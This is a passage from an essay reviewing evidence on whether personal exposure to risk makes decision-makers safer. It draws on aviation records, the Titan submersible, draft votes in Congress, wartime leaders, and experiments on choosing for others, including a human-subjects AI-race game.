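American airlines carried passengers for well over 200 million hours between 2010 and 2024, and only two accidents killed anyone on board, one passenger in each. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. Including that collision, the airlines had about one such accident per 75 million hours. An hour of general aviation was therefore several hundred times as likely to end in a fatal accident. The gap would be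 smaller per flight, because airliners spend more of their time cruising and most accidents happen near take-off or landing, but it would still be very large.

Much of the gap comes from training. An American can qualify as a private pilot after 40 hours of flying, while an airline pilot normally needs 1,500. After that, a private pilot may need only one hour in the air with an instructor every two years. Airline pilots have to pass tests at least once a year, usually in simulators where they can practise engine failures and other emergencies.

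Airline pilots also make fewer decisions alone. A second pilot can point out a mistake or take over, and a dispatcher on the ground has to agree that the flight can leave safely. Airline rules limit how long the crew can work and what weather they can fly in. A private pilot who wants to get home may have nobody to tell her that the clouds are too low. Her plane may have one engine and a yearly inspection, while an airliner has at least two engines, frequent maintenance, and systems that warn the crew about mountains and other aircraft.

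These differences show that people with their lives at stake can still be hundreds of times less safe than people who also have good training, equipment and supervision. They do not show that a pilot's own danger has no effect, because both groups face it. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare these pilots with people who flew similar planes in similar conditions from the ground.

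The risk to airline pilots' careers seems unlikely to explain a difference this large, though a defender of the hypothesis could argue that it gives them more at stake. Losing a career adds little for somebody who may already lose her life. Company jets flown by two professional pilots also have a much better record than private planes flown by one amateur, as one would expect if training and a second pilot matter.

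The comparison counts against Taleb's claim that flying became safe because the system lost its bad pilots. US general aviation loses pilots in about 200 fatal accidents a year, far more than the airlines do, yet it is still much more dangerous. Airlines remove weak pilots mostly by failing them in tests, which works before the pilots have killed anyone and would work even if they weren't aboard the planes they flew.

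### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, the chief executive of the submersible's operator, OceanGate. Rush designed and piloted the vessel, according to Michigan Public (2025).

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), the deaths were preventable and resulted mainly from the way OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected the vessel. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that the company did not have the vessel independently reviewed, as is standard practice. The Titan's sensors recorded signs of trouble in the hull during dives in 2022, but OceanGate did not investigate them properly. Short of money, the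 company then left the vessel outdoors through a Canadian winter, and the changing temperatures weakened the hull further.

Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that people repeatedly warned Rush that the vessel was dangerous. In 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he raised safety concerns. The Coast Guard describes a toxic workplace culture and says the legal process for protecting whistleblowers did not work.

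In its own report, published in October 2025, the NTSB concluded that OceanGate had analysed its sensor data wrongly, and so did not know that the hull was damaged and that the vessel should have been taken out of use at once. The two reports are compatible, because Rush seems to have dismissed general warnings about his design and then missed the specific evidence that the hull was failing. The danger to his own life could have made him careful only if he had believed in it.

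More legal liability would probably not have made Stockton Rush more careful, because the threat of prison adds little when a man is already risking his life on the hull. The Associated Press' *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* (2025) reports that he might have faced criminal charges had he survived.

Rush also passed Taleb and Sandis's test of using his own product. His presence showed passengers that he trusted the hull, but it gave them no evidence of whether he was right. It may have reassured some of them more than it should have.

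One case cannot show whether builders who dive in their own vessels are safer on average, especially since we have heard of the Titan largely because it failed. We also don't know what Rush would have done if he had stayed ashore. He might have sent other people down even more often, or he might have listened more readily to his engineers because the dives mattered less to his pride.

Victor Vescovo, the owner of another submersible, the Limiting Factor, piloted it to the deepest parts of all five oceans. Its builder, Patrick Lahey, also dived in it, as did Jonathan Struwe, a specialist from DNV GL, the company that certified it. All three risked their lives in it, as Rush did in the Titan. The important difference is that an outside organisation had examined the Limiting Factor and could have refused to certify it. Two vessels are too few to prove anything, but the contrast is what one would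 expect if outside inspectors catch mistakes that builders miss because they are too confident.

### Legislators with sons of draft age

Unlike drivers and pilots, who share the danger they create, legislators who vote for a war rarely fight in it. No country seems to have tried Nader's proposal to draft those who vote for war, or their relatives, but American conscription in the twentieth century put some legislators in a similar position. Only men within certain ages could be drafted, so a legislator with a 20-year-old son had more to lose than a colleague with a 20-year-old daughter, and a child's sex is a matter of chance.

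McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin In The Game*, used this natural experiment to study votes in Congress from 1917 to 1974, covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They collected information on 2,287 legislators and 5,737 of their children. They found 248 votes on conscription and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft. This was clear for 140, and the main analysis uses 103. Legislators voted for the draft 58% of the time.

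| Comparison | Difference in support for the draft |
|---|---|
| Legislators with a draft-age son, compared with those with a draft-age daughter | 7 to 11 points lower |
| The same legislators over time, as sons and daughters enter or leave the age range | 6 to 11 points lower |
| Legislators whose only son is just over the upper age limit, compared with just under it | 18.8 points higher |
| One year after the youngest son passes the limit, compared with one year before | about 12.5 points higher |
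| Votes unrelated to the draft, sons compared with daughters | no clear difference |

The first comparison holds the number of children and sons constant, so its result is not simply due to fathers of boys having different politics. It may understate the effect, because a legislator with a daughter might worry about her husband. The comparison of only sons around the age limit avoids this problem, which may be one reason its estimate is larger. A daughter passing the same age made no difference to her parent's votes.

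Legislators' support for the draft rose soon after their sons passed the age limit. The difference was still about 12 points three years later and then shrank. If having a son at risk had led legislators to study the draft more closely and honestly conclude that it was a bad policy, they should have kept opposing it after their sons were safe. McGuirk and his co-authors conclude that legislators were protecting their own families, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

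A son's exposure to the draft had a large effect on legislators' votes relative to the danger he faced. A man registered for the draft had an estimated 0.2% chance of dying in battle. Injury, lost years and the trouble of avoiding service would add to the harm, but one legislator's vote would rarely decide whether the draft continued. Even so, a son's exposure had about as much influence as belonging to the president's party, which was associated with an 11-point increase in support. Perhaps a father finds it hard to vote to send his own son to war even when his vote won't change the outcome.

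They estimate that if every legislator had been exposed in this way, 30 of the 88 votes that the draft's supporters won would have gone the other way. The Senate would have effectively ended the draft in 1970 and voted in 1971 to withdraw from Southeast Asia. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the effect would have been the same for every legislator and that party leaders would have put the same proposals to a vote.

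This is some of the best evidence that exposure changes decisions, but it is less clear that it made them safer. The study includes a House vote in August 1941 on a bill to keep drafted soldiers in the army for another 18 months. The bill passed by 203 votes to 202, less than four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. If one more father had voted against it to protect his son, it could have failed, and the army might have lost many of its trained men just before it needed them. During the Vietnam War, the same motive would have brought soldiers home sooner.

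McGuirk and his co-authors think that legislators with sons at risk gave the draft's human toll its proper weight while their colleagues ignored it. But these legislators may instead have cared too much about their own sons. The researchers also found that legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when the draft was popular. So voters did not always think a legislator served them better when exposure led him to vote against the draft.

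Nader's rule would draft only the families of legislators who voted for war, whereas the sons in the study faced the draft however their fathers voted. A legislator could then protect her children by voting no, even if she expected the war to go ahead and privately supported it. That is a much stronger incentive, but it would also reward legislators for leaving a necessary and unpopular vote to somebody else.

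Family ties may also have restrained kings. McGuirk and his co-authors cite research by Seth Benzell and Kevin Cooke, who found that marriages between royal families helped make European wars less frequent. But a monarch's relatives on the other side were seldom in much physical danger, so these marriages may have prevented wars by making it easier for rulers to negotiate.

### Leaders who have been soldiers

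A leader who has fought in a war knows what it is like, even if she will be far from the next one. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam tested whether military experience affects how likely leaders are to start conflicts in a 2014 study of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. They found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, and former rebels.

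The contrast between soldiers who had and had not seen combat fits Taleb's view that people learn from facing consequences. Military service may make a leader more comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches her the harm it does. The former rebels fit this explanation less well, since many of them had been in great danger. People who join a rebellion are probably unusually willing to take risks, and surviving one may convince them that taking risks works.

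Research on the United States suggests that veterans in general may be more cautious about starting wars, but not about using force once in them. Responsible Statecraft (2020) describes work by the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi on the years from 1816 to 1992. They found that the country was less likely to start a conflict when there were more veterans in Congress and the executive branch, but that governments with more veterans used more force once a conflict had begun.

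Neither study measures what a leader stood to lose at the time of the decision. A president who fought 30 years earlier is in no more danger from a new war than one who never served. Who became a soldier, a rebel or a president was also less random than which legislators had sons. The research is evidence that past danger can shape judgement, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a present threat.

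### Leaders who expect punishment for losing

Some leaders could face prison, exile or death if they lose a war. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that the danger depends on the kind of government. A democratic leader who loses a war on moderate terms will probably lose office but can return to private life. A dictator with a strong secret police can often survive a moderate defeat by crushing his opponents. The leaders in most danger run governments between these two, which shut out much of the population but cannot fully suppress it. Even a moderate defeat can lead to severe personal punishment for them.

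Such leaders have reason to gamble for resurrection, and Goemans found that governments of this kind did tend to keep fighting when they were losing. His main example is Germany in the First World War. He argues that Germany's leaders raised their demands even as their prospects got worse, because only a large victory could satisfy the people at home who might otherwise overthrow them.

Later studies support the idea that the type of punishment matters. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans reported in 2011 that leaders in danger of being overthrown by force were more likely to start international conflicts, while those who risked losing office in the normal way were not. Prorok found in 2016 that civil war leaders who were responsible for the war were more likely to fight on to a decisive victory or a decisive defeat.

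This evidence is weaker than the evidence about legislators' sons. Governments that punish their leaders severely differ from others in many ways, and researchers have to infer what a leader feared from what happened to similar leaders. A government can also fight on because it expects to win, or because the enemy's terms are unbearable for the whole country. But several studies, using different wars and different measures of the danger to leaders, have found results in the same direction.

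The results are also consistent with those for Congress. A legislator could make his son safer by voting for a smaller army or an earlier peace, which would also protect other people's sons. A leader who faces prison for losing can protect himself only by fighting on, but he might have a reason to end a losing war if his children were drafted.

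## What do experiments show about personal stakes and careful choice?

Experimenters can randomly assign who has something at stake, or ask the same person to choose both with and without a stake, which researchers who study wartime leaders can't do. But the stakes are usually only a few dollars, and participants rarely lose their own money.

### Taking risks for a stranger

The case for skin in the game depends on people being less careful with other people's money or safety than with their own. In the simplest test, a person chooses between a safe payment and a gamble, once for herself and once for a stranger. Her choice for the stranger doesn't affect her own pay.

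Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (*Are You Risk Averse over Other People's Money?*, 2011) found that management students in India took more risk for an anonymous stranger than for themselves. The students also took more risk than they thought other people would want, so they were not just following their guess about the stranger's wishes.

In *Risky Shift Versus Cautious Shift* (2009), by contrast, Reynolds, Joseph and Sherwood found that participants took less risk for a group of other people than for themselves. Participants may have been more careful because a bad choice would have harmed several people instead of one. They also chose for themselves first, so some of the difference could be due to second thoughts.

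Very little difference remains when researchers pool many such experiments. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked at random one person choosing for herself and another choosing for somebody else, the second would take the bigger risk about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

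Reviews disagree on whether people take more or less risk when choosing for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. A smaller analysis by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were slightly more cautious for others. The gap grew to a third of a standard deviation when the choice could lead to a loss. But a large Danish experiment by Ola Andersson and colleagues found that people took more risk for others when losses were possible.

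The kind of decision seems to matter more. Batteux and colleagues found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves in medical choices but bolder for them in social ones, such as whether to ask someone on a date. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) found that people were more cautious for a friend about physical dangers such as taking caffeine pills. Most of these choices were imaginary. Still, when physical safety was at stake, people who would not be hurt themselves were, if anything, more careful, which counts against the assumption that personal exposure makes people safer decision-makers. Some of that care may itself come from exposure. In one study, doctors chose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they feared the legal consequences.

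Most participants in this research have been students or other members of the public. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, instead recruited 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees for four experiments, and published his hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. The advisers imagined choosing a pension investment for themselves or for a client, and the managers imagined decisions about layoffs. He found no consistent difference between choices for oneself and for someone else. His samples were too small to detect a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation but would probably have revealed a large one.

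Greater caution on behalf of others may reflect ill will rather than concern. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019) found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option paid better on average. They also used a separate set of choices to class participants as well or ill disposed towards others, and only the ill-disposed participants showed the extra caution. By choosing the safe option for a stranger, these participants denied that person the higher average payoff.

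In most of these experiments, the person choosing had nothing to gain from taking a risk. Taleb and Sandis worry about people who do, such as a fund manager who keeps a share of the profits. In a later experiment, Andersson and colleagues offered people bonuses that rewarded them for taking risks with others' money. The participants took more risk, without much apparent concern for the people who would bear the losses. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people are naturally reckless with others' money, and more to the idea that bonuses for risk-taking make them so.

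### When helping the stranger costs money

If choosing for a stranger costs nothing, a person who does not care about the stranger has no reason to think hard about the choice. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) tried to solve this problem by making participants give up some of their own money. They recruited 300 American adults online and analysed the answers of 267 who had paid attention.

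Suppose a participant likes a certain $9 for herself as much as a 50% chance of $18.50. The researchers then double both amounts and offer them to a stranger. They ask for the smallest amount she would take for herself instead of letting the stranger have $18 for certain, and then ask the same about a 50% chance of $37 for him. If she answers $6 and $4, she values the stranger's gamble less than his certain payment, although she valued the original two options equally for herself. She is therefore more cautious for him than for herself, assuming that doubling the amounts does not change how she feels about the risk.

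About a fifth of participants nearly always kept the money, so their choices gave no useful information about their attitude to a stranger's risks. The table covers the remaining participants. In each cell, the first figure is for gambles with a 50% chance of winning and the second is for gambles with an 80% chance.

| | Choosing for the stranger costs money | Choosing for the stranger is free |
|---|---|---|
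| More cautious for the stranger | 45%, 39% | 25%, 36% |
| Equally cautious | 31%, 33% | 12%, 8% |
| More cautious for themselves | 24%, 28% | 63%, 56% |

Most commonly, participants were more cautious for the stranger when the choice cost them money, and more cautious for themselves when it was free. Agranov and colleagues trust the costly version more, partly because it better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But that question also asked participants to weigh their own money against a stranger's gamble, so it was bound to favour the costly version.

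Participants may also give up less for a stranger's gamble than for a stranger's certain payment because the risk gives them an excuse to keep their money. In a 2016 experiment, Christine Exley found that people use risk as an excuse not to give to charity. Participants needed no such excuse when their choices cost them nothing, and in those cases the extra caution for strangers disappeared.

The method that the researchers call "skin in the game" measures how much the participant will pay to help the stranger. She gives up the same amount whether he wins $37 or nothing, so she does not share in his loss, as she would under Taleb and Sandis's meaning of the term. A test of the hypothesis would have to reduce the participant's own earnings when the stranger's gamble fails, just as the Indian loan officers lost money when loans they had approved defaulted.

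Glenn Harrison and colleagues came closer in a 2012 experiment, in which people chose lotteries individually and then voted on one for their group. Agranov and colleagues report that the voters were about as cautious as when choosing alone, and more cautious if they knew how the others felt about risk. Harrison's team thought their result differed from the earlier one in India because the Indian students had nothing at stake when they chose for strangers. That may be right, but voting in a group also differs from deciding alone in other ways.

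### Larger rewards and familiar mistakes

Exposure might also protect people by making them think harder. Suppose a fault affects one aircraft part in a hundred, and a test for it is right nine times in ten. A part that fails the test has only about an 8% chance of being faulty, because false alarms from the many sound parts far outnumber correct detections of the few faulty ones. Many people would say the part is probably faulty. Someone whose own life depended on the answer would try harder to get it right, but might still get it wrong.

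Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested whether money reduces mistakes of this kind. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi four types of problem that people often get wrong, including one where people tend to ignore how common something is. One group earned nothing extra for a correct answer, a second could earn a normal laboratory bonus, and a third could earn 100 times that bonus, more than a month's income.

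The students who could win the very large bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers were only slightly better or no better. They improved most on trick questions, where a wrong answer comes to mind at once but people can often reject it on a second look. So the bonus made people try harder, but most of their mistakes did not come from a lack of effort. Similarly, the professionals in Mayiwar's study, whose stakes were imaginary, took more risk when he described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else.

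These results are less discouraging for decisions that allow time and outside help. The Nairobi students had to answer immediately and on their own, but a builder who is worried about her own house can pay an engineer to check the foundation.

Very large rewards can make people perform worse. In a 2009 paper, Dan Ariely and colleagues reported an experiment in rural India in which 87 people played six games that tested memory, creativity and coordination. The group offered the largest rewards, which for a perfect performance would have totaled about half a year's ordinary spending, did worst. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pressed keys faster but were worse at adding numbers when offered a large reward.

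Both samples were small, and Enke's much larger sample showed no such collapse. The tasks may explain the difference, since nerves probably interfere more with steering a ball through a maze than with answering a written question. If so, personal danger is more likely to impair a pilot during an emergency landing than an airline manager deciding months earlier how often to inspect the engines. In both studies, people stood to win money rather than lose it, and the threat of a loss might affect them differently.

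### Having to explain a decision

Taleb and Sandis count reputation as skin in the game, and experimenters can easily put it at stake by telling people that they will have to justify their choices. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Monique Pollmann and colleagues in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when they had to account for their decisions.

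But Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of the research that accountability improves judgement only under particular conditions. People think more carefully if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that. If they learn only after committing to a decision that they will have to explain it, they mostly look for arguments to defend it.

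It also matters whether people must justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw that Lerner and Tetlock discuss, business students decided how to spend a company's money and then heard that their choice was doing badly. Those who had to answer for the outcome were more inclined to invest further in that choice than those who had to justify their method. Someone judged on results has a reason to try to rescue a bad decision, much like a leader who keeps fighting a losing war, whereas someone who followed a sensible method can admit that the decision failed.

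*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that blame has a related effect. People choosing for others should prefer a sure gain, for which they can take credit, but gamble to avoid a sure loss, for which others would blame them. In pooled evidence on financial choices, however, Batteux and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with people taking more risk for others over gains and less over losses.

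The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that Welton Chang and colleagues described in 2017. They randomly divided more than a thousand forecasters of world events into groups that had to answer for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for method, and their lead grew. Those who answered for method were better at sharing useful knowledge.

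These forecasters made many predictions and soon found out whether they were right, so they could learn which methods worked. A bank chief whose loans will fail once in thirty years can't learn this way. Outcome accountability therefore suits frequent, visible errors, but for tail risk somebody probably has to examine the decision-maker's method as well.

### A race with a penalty for the winner

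People who might harm others often have competitors, whose progress may matter more to them than the risk to themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy", intended as a simple model of competition between AI developers.

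In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more money immediately. Against a rival who played safe, it earned 2.4 units instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

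The winner could then lose everything she had earned in the race. The chance of this setback was proportional to the share of her moves that were unsafe. If all of them were unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. In the 60% version, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The researchers preregistered the comparison between the 60% and 90% versions, and added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

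| Question | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do people play safer when the maximum risk is 90% instead of 60%? | Preregistered | No significant difference, with about 56% of moves unsafe in both |
| Do people who like risk in a separate gamble play unsafe more often? | Preregistered | No significant link |
| Do people play less safely when the maximum risk is only 10%? | Added later | Yes, with 64% of moves unsafe |
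| Does a rival's unsafe move make an unsafe reply more likely? | Exploratory | Yes, this was the strongest pattern |
| Do people who are behind play unsafe more often? | Exploratory | Perhaps, but only in some situations |

The share of unsafe moves was eight percentage points lower when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 10%, and raising the risk further had no measurable effect. Even the eight-point difference is uncertain, because the researchers ran the 10% version after the other two, and about 70% of its players were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60% version. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe moves was not statistically significant.

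The rules help to explain why the penalty did so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. If she makes one unsafe move, she wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, her chance of a setback is only 10%, so she can expect about 99 units. If all her moves are unsafe, she can expect only 12. A high maximum risk is therefore a good reason to limit unsafe moves but not to avoid them entirely, because the prize is large enough to outweigh a modest chance of losing it.

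Players' odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after their rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. Some pairs may have been more reckless throughout, so this does not prove that players were reacting to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for these differences between pairs, the effect was roughly half as large and of borderline statistical significance. It is plausible that people copy an unsafe rival, but another experiment would have to confirm it, preferably one in which the researchers controlled the rival's moves.

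The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had played safe, those who were further behind chose unsafe moves more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the calculation. After rounds in which a player had been unsafe herself, being further behind was, if anything, associated with slightly fewer unsafe moves.

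The researchers attribute the greater risk-taking by players who were behind to a fear of losing the race. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves without any danger and earn more from each one. Players who were behind may have taken more risks because they were less exposed, as the skin-in-the-game hypothesis would predict.

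Players in the race could not harm anyone outside it, and every player had a rival. The experiment therefore cannot show whether exposing decision-makers to personal risk would protect the public, or how much competition adds to risk-taking. It does suggest that a penalty on the winner is a weak restraint when the prize is large and the loser gets almost nothing.

### From a few pounds to ruin

Players in the race experiment could earn at most £5 in bonuses, and a setback took away only money they had just won. People tend to be bolder with easily gained money, which economists call the house-money effect. Cárdenas, Roux and colleagues (2014), in *Is it my money or not?*, measured this effect with 122 students by giving some of them the money three weeks before they had to risk it, so that it would feel like their own. They found only a small effect, which eases the concern about using an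 experimenter's money but not the concern that the sums are small.

In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported that people became much more cautious when the experimenters multiplied real payments by 20 or more. Multiplying imaginary payments made little difference. Experiments with small payments may therefore understate how careful people would be with their savings, and people's answers to questions about imaginary disasters may not predict well how they would behave in real ones.

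Risks are also easier to see in the laboratory than outside it. Players in the race could see their exact chance of a setback on the screen after every round, while an owner-builder may not know that her foundation is weak. A half-hour experiment can also test only the incentive effect, not whether exposure removes bad decision-makers over time, because a player who loses everything still leaves with her participation fee.

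Experiments are most useful for finding out how people respond, such as whether a larger reward produces better answers or only longer ones. They are much less useful for predicting how strongly people respond when they could lose their homes or lives. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that could measure that, so estimates have to come from people who faced such losses anyway, like the New England bank presidents whose wives' property was at risk.
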